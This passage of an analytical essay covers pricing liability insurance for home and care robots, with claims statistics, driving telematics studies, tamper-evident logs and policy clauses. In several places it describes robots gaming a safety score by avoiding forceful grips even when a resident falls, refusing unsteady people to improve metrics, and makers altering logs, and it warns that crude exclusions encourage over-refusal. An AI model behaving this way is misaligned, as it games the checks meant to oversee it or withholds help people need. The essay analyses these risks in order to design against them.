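| Limited-fluctuation credibility | 0.57 | $17 |
| Bayesian updating | 1.0 | $30 |
| The year's record only | 1.2 | $36 |

If the true rate were 0.5, a year with 12 or more claims would happen about once in 180 years, yet the older method barely changes its estimate after such a year. It was designed for insurers with a sound existing rate, such as one based on decades of car accidents, and it gives that rate all the weight not given to the new record. Here that is 89.5%, which is too much for a rate calculated by doubling a figure for dogs.

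The Bayesian answer also depends on judgement. An underwriter who trusted the stand-ins more could use shape 20 and rate 40, which has the same average of 0.5. Twelve claims would then raise the estimate only to 32/50, or 0.64, and the premium to about $19. The advantage is that this underwriter has to state that the stand-ins are worth 40 million hours of robot experience, and a colleague can dispute that figure.

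The choice also affects robots' behaviour. If the premium rises only from $15 to $17 after a bad year, the maker gains little by fixing the grip that caused the claims. If the premium doubles, the maker has a reason to fix the grip, but also a reason to switch off tasks that involve gripping.

### No claims at all

Many early fleets will have no claims to report, and their makers will argue that the robots are safe. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a fleet has had no claims in n hours, its claim rate is below 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. This is because a fleet with a rate of r claims per hour has no claims in n hours with probability e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

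A pilot with 100 robots produces 100,000 hours in a year. With no claims, the upper limit on the claim rate is 30 per million hours, which corresponds to a premium of $900 per robot-year, so the pilot rules out very little. To show a rate below 0.5 per million hours, the maker would need 6 million hours without a claim, or 6,000 robots running for a year.

The best estimate is below the upper limit. If the insurer starts from the same gamma curve as before, the claim-free pilot lowers the expected rate from 0.5 to 2/4.1, or 0.49, and the premium by less than 40 cents. A claim-free year for all 10,000 robots would lower the rate to 2/14, or 0.14, and the premium to about $4. But the insurer should wait before relying on such a year. In many American states an injured person has two years or more to sue, so a fleet with no claims in December may have several from that year by the following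 summer.

### When an update changes the robot

These calculations assume that next year's robots will behave like last year's. A car insurer can usually make a similar assumption about a driver, but a manufacturer can replace a robot's software overnight.

If the maker sends out an update every month, the fleet of 10,000 robots runs each version for a total of about 830,000 hours. At 0.5 claims per million hours, two versions in three would be replaced before causing a claim. The insurer could not tell from claims alone which version was dangerous, so its price would depend on how well the maker produces and tests updates.

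One remedy is to give old hours less weight. After a major update the underwriter might keep a quarter of the evidence, which changes the curve's shape and rate from 14 each to 3.5 each. The expected claim rate is still 1.0, but the underwriter is less sure of it, so new evidence changes the premium more. If the new version causes two claims in 10 million hours, the premium falls to about $12, instead of $20 with the old hours at full weight. If it causes twenty, the premium rises to about $52 instead of $43.

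How much of the earlier claims record an underwriter should discard after an update depends on what the update changed. A change to the way the robot holds people makes earlier grip injuries a poor guide to future ones, but it doesn't affect the evidence on battery fires. The underwriter therefore needs to know what is in each update, and the maker may not be able to explain how retraining a model changed the robot's movements.

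Trout and colleagues would rely more on tests. Tests assess the current version, whereas claims data on such a fast-changing technology soon go out of date. They can also distinguish between two products that share an AI model but have different safeguards. Insurers already give discounts for good engineering. Nuclear plants can get up to about 40% off on the basis of safety reports, and companies with excellent cybersecurity can get up to 25% off. A robot with a separate circuit that limits its grip could get a similar discount before it has a track record.

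Tests have to be very large to rule out rare accidents. Suppose a new version of a robot helps an instrumented dummy to stand 5,000 times without one dangerous grip. By the rule of three, the chance of a dangerous grip could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. At that rate, a fleet that helped people up a million times a year might produce 600 dangerous grips. Li adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that software agents do not always behave the same way twice, and that their records often leave it unclear what they did and why. If robots have the same problems, completing a list of tasks once would be weak evidence of safety.

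### One faulty update and a hundred injuries

The twelve claims in the example could have come from twelve unrelated accidents. If instead one faulty update made the robots grip too hard and injured 100 people before the maker withdrew it, the claims would cost $3 million, compared with the $150,000 the insurer first expected for the year. The original premiums would take twenty years to cover that amount.

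Madhok, an analyst at the broker Willis, says faults such as bad updates, cloud outages and navigation errors could affect thousands of robots at once, though she calls such scenarios speculative. Driverless cars have already had faults of this kind. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after some drove into closed construction zones on freeways, but nobody reported an injury.

Covering more customers averages out independent accidents but not a shared fault, as Xu and colleagues show. If a bad year has probability q and costs D more per robot than an ordinary one, the variance of the average cost per robot approaches

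q(1 − q)D²

as the fleet grows, instead of approaching zero. Suppose a disastrous update has a 1% chance each year and costs $300 per robot. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) then never falls below about $30 per robot. Ordinary accidents contribute less than $7 in a fleet of 10,000 and less than $1 in a fleet of a million. Insuring several makers helps only if their robots do not depend on the same supplier. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments.

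The expected cost of the disaster is 1% of $300, or $3 per robot. The insurer must also have $3 million available in case it happens. If investors want 8% a year for keeping that money at risk, the annual charge is $240,000, or $24 per robot, which is more than the original pure premium for all the ordinary accidents.

Reinsurance could take over this risk, but only if the contract applies to the total of the claims. A reinsurer that pays the part of each claim above $100,000 would pay nothing here, because each claim is for $30,000. The insurer could instead limit its own payments to, say, $1 million for any one fault, which would leave the injured people with an average of $10,000 each from the policy. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude shared losses that they can't yet insure, such as those from a failure at a company that supplies AI models.

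The maker can reduce the risk much more directly by sending each update to 500 robots first. If the fault shows up there, it injures about five people and costs $150,000. An insurer that trusted this arrangement could drop most of the $24 charge, which would reward careful engineering without making the robots refuse any tasks. The trial works only if the fault appears quickly. A fault that injures people only in winter, when they wear thick sleeves, would not show up in a June trial.

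### Charging for what nobody knows yet

An insurer also charges for uncertainty about the claim rate. If the true rate is twice its estimate, the insurer has underpriced every policy, and selling more policies increases its loss. Xu and colleagues therefore add a charge to the expected loss, based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In their simulations, the largest such charge they tested raised the chance that premiums covered a period's costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover at that price.

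A charge like this falls most heavily on new capabilities. Suppose the insurer prices each skill at its expected claim rate plus one standard deviation. It has a long record for folding laundry, with shape 50 and rate 100, and hardly any for helping people to stand, with shape 0.5 and rate 1. Both curves average 0.5 claims per million hours, but the standard deviation is 0.07 for laundry and 0.71 for standing. As a result, 1,000 hours of laundry cost about $17 to insure and 1,000 hours of helping people to stand cost about $36. Helping costs about twice as much because it is new, not because anyone has shown it to be more dangerous.

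A household that had paid $20,000 for a robot would hardly notice the $19 difference. In a care home, where the ordinary charge might be $2,000 a year, doubling it could easily lead a manager to switch the skill off. The insurer would then gain no more experience with the skill and have no reason to lower the price. Even if the skill stayed on and claims arrived exactly as expected, the price would take 17 million hours to fall to $20, or 34 years if 10,000 robots each spent 50 hours a year helping people to stand.

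This problem especially affects general-purpose robots. Xu and colleagues prove that the more features it takes to describe a job, the more past jobs an insurer needs before it can rely on trace-based prices. They conclude that insurers should cover agents only in defined roles with limited permissions. A robot that will try anything its owner asks has no such role. Its maker could get cover most cheaply by limiting it to a short list of tasks, but this would probably exclude some of the most beneficial ones.

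The insurer could cover all of the robot's work but price it by role, with one rate for laundry, another for cooking and a provisional rate for anything new. It could also refund part of the charge for uncertainty if the expected claims didn't come. Some business policies already adjust the premium this way after the year ends. A care home that tried a new robot skill would pay the higher price at first, then get some money back if residents turned out to be safe with it.

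## Using robot logs to adjust the price

Insurers learn about a robot slowly from claims, because most robots never have one. The 10,000 robots in the last example produced 12 claims in a year, so nearly all of them had no claims record. Each one would still have made thousands of grips, dropped a few things and come close to hurting somebody. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) argues that records of such events are especially valuable where claims are sparse. Car insurers have the most experience with pricing insurance from data that the insured machine records about its own use, which they call telematics.

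### How driving becomes a discount

In a typical American programme, a new customer plugs a small device into the car. It records mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking, and sometimes location and sharp turns. The insurer then estimates how each habit relates to claims. One common model, which *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) describes, starts with the distance driven and adds facts such as the share of driving at night or above the speed limit. In simplified form:

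expected claims = distance × base rate × night factor × braking factor

Suppose the base rate is 0.05 claims per 10,000 kilometres, and a woman drives that far in a year. She often drives at night, which multiplies her expected claims by 1.3, but she rarely brakes hard, which multiplies them by 0.8. The result is 0.052 expected claims for the year, 4% more than average. The insurer converts this figure into a score and the score into a discount.

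*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) describes one such programme. Drivers got up to 10% off for joining. The insurer updated the discount after 75 days of driving and removed the monitoring device after 26 weeks at most. The permanent discount could reach 25% and averaged 12%, and a bad score never raised the premium. The device beeped at every hard brake. The company did not publish its formula, so drivers knew roughly which habits earned a discount but not how much each was worth.

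### Safer drivers and safer driving

Monitored drivers have fewer accidents than other drivers, but this could be because careful drivers are more likely to sign up. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) separated this selection from real changes in driving, using claims and other data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. They compared each monitored driver's claims during monitoring with the same driver's claims after the device came out. To remove general trends, they subtracted the change in claims among unmonitored drivers over the same months.

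Drivers filed about 0.009 fewer claims per half-year while the device was in the car, a fall of about 30% when adjusted to a full six months of monitoring. Safer driving during monitoring explains 64% of the 0.014-claim gap between monitored and unmonitored drivers, but it ended when the monitoring did. The rest of the gap arose because safer drivers were more likely to choose monitoring. The volunteers may also have found it easier to improve than other drivers would.

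The score still predicted claims after the device was removed. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the next six months. The best fifth of monitored drivers had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst fifth had 40% more.

Soleymanian and colleagues studied how customers drove. Of 135,540 new customers, 40,527 joined the programme, and after six months they braked hard 21% less often but did not drive less. The improvement was larger in states with higher premiums, where a discount was worth more, so the discount probably mattered as well as the beeping. About 35% of participants left early, and those who braked hard seem to have been more likely to leave. This exaggerates the fall in the raw average, from 5.5 hard brakes a day to fewer than three, but the 21% estimate comes from following the same drivers over time.

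Feedback alone can also change driving. Cambridge Mobile Telematics, a company that makes driving apps, compared about 325 users who could see their scores with about 370 who could not, though both groups knew the app was recording them. Feedback reduced hard brakes per hour by about 15%.

More recent research uses scores to give advice. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) tested this on simulated data resembling about 100,000 Canadian policies. Its model predicted a claim frequency of 22% for one driver who drove mostly in the evening rush hour and had braked and accelerated sharply. Moving to the morning rush hour and avoiding the sharp manoeuvres lowered the prediction to 7%. But the prediction is based on which drivers have claims, so it may not match what would happen if one driver changed. If evening drivers crash more because many are tired after work, a tired driver gains little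 by switching to mornings. Treating a change in the prediction as a change in the risk is an easy mistake to make with robots too.

### Drivers who play to the score

Tesla gives its drivers a Safety Score, which it first used to choose who could test its self-driving software. According to Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes*, the score counted hard braking, sharp turns, close following, collision warnings and forced shutdowns of Autopilot, but not speeding. One driver reported raising his score by not braking for a cyclist who had crossed against a red light. He also drove extra laps of the block before going home. Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* objected that braking hard is the right response when a child runs into the road.

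Tesla later added exceptions. Its *Previous Safety Score Versions* describes a formula, since replaced, that excluded hard braking at a yellow light in newer cars, but only if the car had detected the light. Otherwise, the braking lowered the driver's score.

These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured how often drivers refuse to brake in order to improve their scores. Jin and Vasserman's results suggest that most drivers do not, since claims would be unlikely to have fallen by 30% if they did.

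A robot's maker could game a score much more thoroughly than a driver can, because the maker can train the robot's software on the scoring formula. Suppose an insurer counts every grip above 80 newtons. A robot that never exceeds 79 newtons would get a perfect score, but it would let go of a resident who slipped. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, if the engineers reward the software for a good score. The insurer could exempt hard grips that stop a fall, but the robot's own software would then have to determine whether the resident was falling, just as Tesla's cars had to detect the yellow light.

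### When software drives the car

Lemonade's discount for Tesla owners, introduced in Arizona in January 2026, is the closest existing product to insurance priced from a robot's log. It cuts the price of each mile driven by Tesla's Full Self-Driving software by about 50%. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Lemonade's models distinguish automated miles from human ones and account for the software version. Lemonade receives the data through a connection that Tesla provides, with the owner's permission.

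Lemonade justifies the discount with Tesla's own figures, which show 52% fewer crashes with the software on. In those figures, the reduction is 63% on non-highway roads but only 14% on highways. A driver who uses the software only on highways therefore gets a much larger discount than Tesla's figures support. InsideEVs adds that the software still needs a driver to supervise it, so its safety record partly reflects human attention. The record of a home robot that hands its hardest grasps to a remote operator would likewise partly reflect the operator's skill.

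Tesla's own insurance offers at most 10% off for using its Full Self-Driving software, according to Electrek, and drivers get the full discount once the software drives at least half their miles. The formula in Tesla's *Safety Score* gives every mile under Full Self-Driving a score of 100 however the software drove, which benefits Tesla as the software's maker. For example, a driver who scores 80 and lets the software drive half their miles gets 90.

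Waymo's robotaxis are a cleaner case because nobody sits in the driver's seat. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re produced the first large comparison using insurance claims. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, covered 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over the same distance. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

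That study is now out of date, as the fleet has driven more than ten times as far. According to Waymo, by June 2026 it had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded research group IIHS, covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes of the sort people report to the police and found 68% fewer than for human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, it had 4% more of these crashes than human drivers.

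Those percentages took a lot of work to calculate. Driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. IIHS researchers therefore read the reports and judged that a person would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes. They also needed mileage, which companies don't have to disclose. Waymo does so voluntarily but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. Waymo's own comparison also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, warns that reading reports by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

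### Comparing a robot with a human carer

Police reports and mileage records made the driving comparison possible, but care has no such records. Care homes record falls, but they don't usually count how many times a carer helped someone to stand and nothing happened. In private homes, often nobody records the falls or the safe assists.

An equivalent study would count requests for help, whoever answers them. It would use one definition of injury for robots and carers, such as any injury that needs medical treatment within two days. Staff would have to check both groups for bruises in the same way, because a robot's force sensor will flag hard grips that a tired carer forgets. The residents in each group would need to be equally frail, which is easiest to arrange by choosing at random which wards get the robot first. Researchers should also count falls in the hour after any request, including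 those the robot declined or no carer answered, because a robot could otherwise improve its result by refusing the unsteadiest residents.

Such a study could be smaller than Waymo's record suggests. Suppose carers injure someone once in 10,000 requests and robots half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 450,000 requests in each group. A group of just over 200 residents, each asking for help six times a day, would make that many in a year. Wards differ in staffing and layout, so the study would need more wards than this calculation implies, but a few large care companies could manage it.

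### What a robot's log should contain

A useful log records the robot's behaviour along with enough context to interpret it. The table suggests what an insurer might ask for.

| Signal | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | Peak force, duration, part of the body, and whether the robot meant to touch the person | Supporting someone's weight takes more force than a careless bump |
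| Speed near people | Speed and distance whenever someone is within a metre | A robot that hurries to catch someone looks reckless |
| Drops | The object, its weight, whether it was hot or sharp, and who was near | A robot that carries only towels has harmless drops |
| Near misses | Moments when the robot had to stop or swerve to avoid a person | Better sensors notice more near misses |
| Remote takeovers | Start and end times, who asked for the takeover, and why | An early request for help can be good judgement |
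| Software version | The version running at the time, and the date of each update | Some robots may adapt to one home without a new version number |
| Refusals and unfinished tasks | What the person asked for, the robot's reason, and what it did instead | A correct refusal looks the same as a timid one |

Incident totals mean little unless the log also records the number of attempts. Twenty hard grips in a month would be alarming if the robot had helped someone to stand 25 times, but less so if it had helped 600 times.

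Near misses are attractive to insurers because they are much more common than injuries. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) built a model from data from driver-assistance systems in cars, and the model fitted near misses considerably better than standard models did. The insurer still has to show that robots with more near misses go on to cause more injuries.

### Testing whether a signal predicts claims

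To test a signal such as hard grips per 100 assisted stands, an insurer would first write down its definition, so that nobody could adjust it later to fit the claims. It would then measure the signal from January to June and count claims from July to December. The periods are separate because an accident also changes the log. If a robot breaks someone's arm, its log will show a hard grip that day and perhaps fewer lifts for months afterwards.

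Next, the insurer would compare robots that do similar work in similar homes. Robots in care homes grip people more often and also cause more claims, so a comparison across all robots would make gripping look dangerous even if every grip were gentle. The insurer would then check the result on robots it had left out of the first analysis, and again after the next major software update.

The main obstacle is that home robots would produce few claims. The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study filed about 0.1 liability claims a year each, so 10,000 of them would file about 1,000. At the updated rate from the earlier example, one claim per million hours, 10,000 home robots would produce ten. Suppose the fifth of robots with the most hard grips caused five of those ten claims. If hard grips did not predict claims, a result at least that strong would still happen about 3% of the time. If the insurer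 tested all seven signals in the table and none of them predicted claims, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 21%. With 100 claims, 50 of them from the same fifth, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. Insurers could reach 100 claims sooner by pooling their records.

Until then, the insurer can only give the log modest weight alongside its prior estimate and the claims record. It should also check how severe the injuries are. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index* points out that most telematics scores predict how often claims happen and ignore what they cost. A robot that often bumps into people's shins may be cheaper to insure than a 60-kilogram robot that almost never falls over, because a single fall could seriously injure someone.

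A signal can pass all of these tests and still encourage the wrong behaviour in robots. Since few falls after a refusal lead to claims, a model trained on claims would probably give a discount to the robot that refuses most. Insurers can use refusal records to detect over-caution, but only if they keep those records out of the discount formula.

### Who can respond to the price

A driver who hears the device beep can brake earlier the next day, but a robot's owner cannot make it grip more gently, because the maker trains its software. Charging the household for hard grips makes it pay for behaviour that the maker largely controls.

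The household controls where and when the robot works. It can clear the floor, keep the robot out of the kitchen while children are there, or stop asking it to help with standing. A discount based on grip force would encourage people to stop asking for help with standing, even if that help prevented falls. Lemonade's discount may likewise change how often Tesla owners switch on the driving software, by persuading them to use it more, but it doesn't directly improve the software. Lemonade also promises lower prices as new versions improve, and Tesla might put some engineering effort into gaining that selling point.

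The size of the saving also matters. Suppose a gentler grip lowers the pure premium from $30 to $20 per robot-year. Each of 10,000 households would save $10 a year and hardly notice. If the maker insured the whole fleet, it would save $100,000 a year, enough to pay for at least part of the engineering. An insurer that covers both could price the household's policy on clear floors and prompt updates, and the maker's on force, drops and near misses.

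A robot maker's safety improvements could also last longer than a driver's. The drivers Jin and Vasserman studied improved only while the device was in the car, whereas a gentler grip stays in the robot's software until an update changes it. Since any update could undo the improvement, the insurer would have to keep monitoring each version instead of stopping after six months.

### Event recorders and tampering

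A pricing log can consist of daily totals, but accident investigators need more detail. An event recorder continually stores the most recent sensor data, say the last minute, and overwrites older data. When triggered, it saves that minute and the next one. The triggers should include impacts, drops, emergency stops, remote takeovers and a person falling nearby. Without the last of these, a robot that declined to help someone would have no record of what followed.

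Recorders may make people more careful. Soleymanian and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Fincham and others that linked the mere presence of crash recorders in vehicles to fewer accidents, though this was only a correlation. Recorders in robots could have this effect on remote operators who know they are being recorded, but not on the robots themselves.

Recorders also help settle which policy pays. For *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Yoav Levy, head of Upstream, which monitors connected vehicles and announced in October that it would extend the service to robots. Levy points out that hacking, faulty software and bad setup can all lead a robot to cause the same damage, but each may fall under a different policy. Two insurers, MSI and Nationwide, have invested in Upstream, but the company did not answer when Hinton asked whether they use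 its data in underwriting. Upstream relies on data that machines already send, so it can add little when a fleet sends almost none.

The party with the most to lose from a log often controls it. The maker could delete a minute of damaging records, or an owner could unplug the robot before it uploads them. One protection is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone then changes or deletes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. If the robot also sends its newest code to an independent company each day, the maker cannot secretly recalculate all the codes.

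This protects entries only after the robot has written them, so it does not help if the maker's software reports 60 newtons when the hand pressed with 110, or records a remote takeover as a routine check. For the most important signals, an insurer should want a separate sensor and circuit that the learned software cannot alter. It should also check when gaps in the recordings occur. It should investigate a robot whose recordings stop only around accidents, but one that loses its connection every night probably has bad Wi-Fi.

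### When the maker owns the evidence

A court may order a robot's maker to hand over data after an injury, but an underwriter needs data beforehand, from thousands of robots that have not hurt anyone, and the maker decides whether to provide it. Lemonade depends on Tesla for driving data while competing with Tesla's own insurance. A robot maker that started an insurer could withhold its records from competing insurers, which would then have to price its robots without them.

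In Jin and Vasserman's model, forcing an insurer to make its monitoring data public left consumers worse off, because the insurer had less reason to pay drivers for the data and so collected less of it. This argument against forced sharing is weaker for robots. Their makers already collect data to train the software, and would probably continue even if they had to share some of it with insurers. Insurers need at least a count of hours and attempts alongside the accidents, which most robotaxi companies still don't publish.

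### Recording in bedrooms and bathrooms

In *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, Ben-Shahar (2023) argues that resistance to tracking in cars does serious harm to society, because tracking saves lives. The fall in claims among monitored drivers supports him. But a care robot records people undressing, using the toilet and taking their medicine, while a car mostly records where someone went and how they drove. The robot also records visitors and paid carers who never agreed to the policy, and residents with dementia who may be unable to agree.

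A discount is unlikely to persuade households to share their robot's log. Jin and Vasserman estimated that being monitored cost the average driver the equivalent of $93, counting lost privacy, extra effort and the bother of deciding. The pure premium for the invented home robot was between $15 and $30 a year. If people minded a robot's log as much as a device in the car, even free insurance would not make up for it. A household also gains less safety from sharing the log with its own insurer, since it cannot retrain the robot.

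The robot could calculate the week's totals itself and send the insurer only those, without any pictures. The totals might be 41 assisted stands, two hard grips, one drop and three refusals. The event recorder could keep video in the robot, locked with a key that the resident or a trusted relative holds, and release it only after a claim. In the bathroom, the robot could record forces, joint positions and a rough outline of the body instead of video.

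Each of these protections removes something an underwriter would like to know. An underwriter who sees only a total of two hard grips cannot tell whether either one stopped a fall, and a household that never unlocks its video could conceal its own mistakes. Switching off all recording in the bathroom would be the worst compromise. Wet floors and low toilets make it one of the places where a resident is most likely to need a firm grip. Without recordings, the insurer would have no evidence about the help that matters most, and might well charge extra for it or refuse to cover it.

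## Writing conditions on what the robot may do

A saving of $10 a year won't persuade many households to change how they use a robot, but the prospect of losing $300,000 of cover might. An insurer can put that cover at risk by adding exclusions and conditions to the policy. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, notes that an exclusion is harsh after an accident, when the policyholder loses all cover for it, but gives people a strong reason to avoid the excluded behaviour beforehand. An exclusion has this effect only if policyholders know about it and can act on it.

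A term's force also depends on its legal type. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains that under English law, an insurer can decline a claim if the policyholder breaches a "condition precedent". If the policyholder breaches an ordinary condition, the insurer can only claim damages, which are usually small because the breach has rarely caused it much loss. An ordinary condition to report near misses would therefore have almost no force.

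### Eight terms and their effects

| Term | Who can comply | How the insurer would find a breach | What happens to the injured person if the insurer refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded tasks | The owner, by not asking; the maker, by switching off the skill | The robot's task log, or the accident itself | She has to collect from an owner or maker who may not have the money |
| Speed and force caps | The maker | A separate sensor that the learned software cannot alter | She depends on the maker's assets, which may be small at a start-up |
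| Human confirmation | The owner, care staff or a remote operator | Missing approvals in the log | She loses out because someone else forgot to press a button |
| Approved software version | The maker, by releasing it; the owner, by installing it | The version number in the log | She loses out over an update she probably never heard of |
| Notice of new capabilities | The maker | A skill in the log that the maker never declared | Everyone the new skill injures loses the same cover |
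| Incident reporting | The maker or care home | A lawsuit over an accident nobody reported | A late report can cost her the insurer's money |
| Remote disablement | The maker, and an owner who keeps the robot online | A test signal that gets no answer | She depends on the maker's or owner's assets |
| Deductible borne by the maker | The maker | An unpaid bill | She gets full payment if the insurer pays first and bills the maker later |

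If the insurer refuses to pay a $60,000 claim and the son who owes the money has $15,000 in savings, the injured neighbour may never receive the remaining $45,000.

Task exclusions are the easiest conditions to write, but they encourage refusal. If a policy excludes giving medicines, the robot won't hand anyone the wrong pill, but it also won't bring a resident the pill box her pharmacist filled, and she may miss her heart tablets. Excluding hot liquids keeps the robot from scalding a guest with soup, but a man with a tremor may then carry the pan himself. An insurer could instead cover bringing pharmacist-filled boxes and carrying hot liquids in lidded flasks. A ban on unsupervised time with children is harder to follow because it's unclear whether a parent in the next room is supervising. The robot could keep its arms still when it sees a child and no adult, but it might overlook a toddler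 behind the sofa.

Speed caps reduce the force of collisions but make the robot slower to catch someone who is falling. Suppose a resident starts to fall a metre away and the robot has 0.7 seconds to reach her. At 0.5 metres per second, the top speed China's new standards suggest near people, it covers only 35 centimetres. An insurer could allow higher speeds in emergencies if the maker showed that the robot reliably recognises a fall.

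Human confirmation suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to start a lift, but it can't work when the robot has to catch someone who is falling. If the robot asks a nurse for approval fifty times a shift, she will probably start approving without looking, so the insurer should require confirmation only for a few risky tasks.

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* already covers software terms in insurance for self-driving cars. It makes the car's insurer pay people injured when the car drives itself. The insurer may exclude an insured person's own injury if the accident resulted directly from software changes that the policy prohibited and that person made or knew about, or from that person's failure to install an update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The insurer must still pay injured people the policy doesn't insure, but it can recover the money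 from the insured person at fault, to the extent the policy allows. It can also claim from anyone else who is liable, such as the car's maker.

The Act does not cover home robots, but an insurer could write the same arrangement into a robot policy. The policy would need a better definition of an essential update. Mills & Reeve's *Self driving cars and safety critical software* pointed out that the bill's definition was circular, since it called an update safety-critical if using the vehicle without it would be unsafe. For robots, the maker could label each update as essential or not. The insurer should also let urgent repairs go out before it has approved them. Otherwise, if approval took six weeks, a robot that grips too hard would keep doing so throughout that time.

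Notice of new capabilities gives an underwriter time to test them and set a provisional price. But a general-purpose robot may be able to do things its maker never listed, and a maker could describe a new capability as an improvement to an old one. The policy could define a new capability by how it might affect people, for instance as any task in which the robot bears part of someone's weight for the first time.

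A duty to report incidents helps the insurer find faults early, but if each report raises the premium, makers and care homes have a reason not to report. The insurer could promise not to use near-miss reports in pricing. It should ask for reports of falls that happen after the robot refuses a task, as well as injuries from contact. Under an ordinary liability policy, most American states require the insurer to show that a late report harmed it before it can refuse the claim.

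The British household policy that Simms describes pays to disable a robot safely after a malfunction. A condition could go further and require the maker to be able to disable every robot remotely, which would limit the damage from a faulty update. The maker should be able to switch off one skill and let the robot finish what it is doing, so that it doesn't drop a resident who is halfway out of a chair. An insurer with the right to order a shutdown might use it too readily, because it doesn't pay for most of the falls that happen while the robots are off.

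With a $5,000 deductible, the twelve claims in the earlier example would cost the maker up to $60,000. Logue explains that deductibles work best when a small investment nearly eliminates a risk. A better grip sensor might be such an investment, but the maker could also avoid the deductible by having its robots stop touching people.

### Two ways to write a lifting clause

An insurer worried about broken bones could write this condition:

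> The robot shall not lift or support a person. The insurer will not pay for an injury that happens while it does so.

A graded clause would take more work:

> The insurer covers injuries that happen while the robot helps a person to stand or walk, on the following terms. A nurse or physiotherapist must have assessed the person's mobility in the past 90 days and found that she can carry at least two-thirds of her own weight. The robot's current software must have passed an independent test showing that the robot supports the trunk with no more than 250 newtons and presses on an arm with no more than 60 newtons, although it may exceed these limits for up to two seconds to stop a fall. If either of these terms is not met, the robot must call a carer, bring the person's walking frame and stay beside her until the carer comes. If the policyholder breaches any of these terms, the insurer will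 still pay the injured person and may recover the money from the policyholder.

The numbers are invented, and a real insurer would need medical advice on them. The two clauses would lead to quite different behaviour.

| Situation | Crude clause | Graded clause |
|---|---|---|
| A 70-kilogram resident, assessed last month, needs support for a third of her weight | Declines | Helps, using about 230 newtons |
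| A 95-kilogram resident needs support for half his weight | Declines | Calls a carer and stays with him |
| A resident trips while walking beside the robot | Does not catch her | Tries to catch her |
| The maker changed the robot's grip yesterday and nobody has tested it | Declines | Calls a carer until the software passes the test |

In the second and fourth cases, the robot doesn't lift anyone under either clause, but only the graded clause requires it to do something else. The crude clause lets the robot refuse and leave the resident to get up alone. The crude clause is also vague about what counts as support. If a resident grabs the robot's arm as it passes, the robot is supporting her, and a maker that read the clause strictly might train it to pull away.

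The graded clause has its own problems. A resident who was steady at her assessment may be dizzy after starting a new medicine. Staff who are short of time might record generous assessments so that they can use the robot. A private household may have no nurse to do the assessment and would then need a visiting physiotherapist. After an accident, the adjuster would have to check an assessment, a test certificate and a force log, while the crude clause requires only proof that the robot was holding someone.

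American law gives insurers another reason to prefer the crude clause. Logue explains that the rule on careless undertakings also applies to insurers that inspect their customers or set safety standards for them. Some officials at large insurers told him this made them reluctant to get involved in customers' safety decisions, though he could not verify how much it affected what insurers do. In King v. National Spa & Pool Institute, which he describes, a court held that a trade association owed a duty of reasonable care when it set standards for diving boards. A resident with broken ribs might similarly sue the insurer that chose the 250-newton limit, but she would have much less basis for suing one that had excluded lifting. Some states protect insurers from such claims. Elsewhere, an insurer could reduce the risk of being sued by relying on limits set by an independent laboratory.

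### Dogs, pools and leaking pipes

Insurers have long set terms for hazards in the home. Some American insurers refuse to cover households with dogs of certain breeds, or charge them more. The association of state insurance regulators reports that even vets and shelter staff can't reliably identify the breed of many dogs by sight, and that there is no conclusive evidence that particular breeds lead to more claims (NAIC, 2024).

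Agency Checklists' *Statutory Report to Legislature Outlines Top Dog-Related Home Insurance Claims* (2021) covers 428 claims that Massachusetts insurers received in 2020. The breed was undefined in 25% of claims and mixed in 21%. Pit bulls accounted for 9.6%, slightly less than Labradors. The dog was off its leash in 74% of claims. These shares don't measure risk, because the insurers did not know how many dogs of each breed there were or how much time dogs spent off the leash. But an owner can at least comply with a policy term about leashes, whereas they can't change their dog's breed.

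Breed lists affected who could get cover, but it is much less clear that they reduced bites. Some owners said they lied about their dog's type, according to Claims Journal's *Connecticut Lawmaker Seeks to Ban Homeowner Insurance Link to Dogs* (2015). Others may have given up their dogs. *Housing-related companion animal relinquishment across 21 animal shelters in the United States* (Applebaum, Loney and colleagues, 2024) examined 28,424 animals that entered shelters for housing reasons and linked 27% to pet restrictions. The study mostly concerned rented housing, and the records did not show whether an insurer was behind a restriction. Dog-injury claims rose by 48% in the decade to 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Dog Bite Claims Soar in Frequency and Cost* (2025), but nobody knows how many there would have been without the lists.

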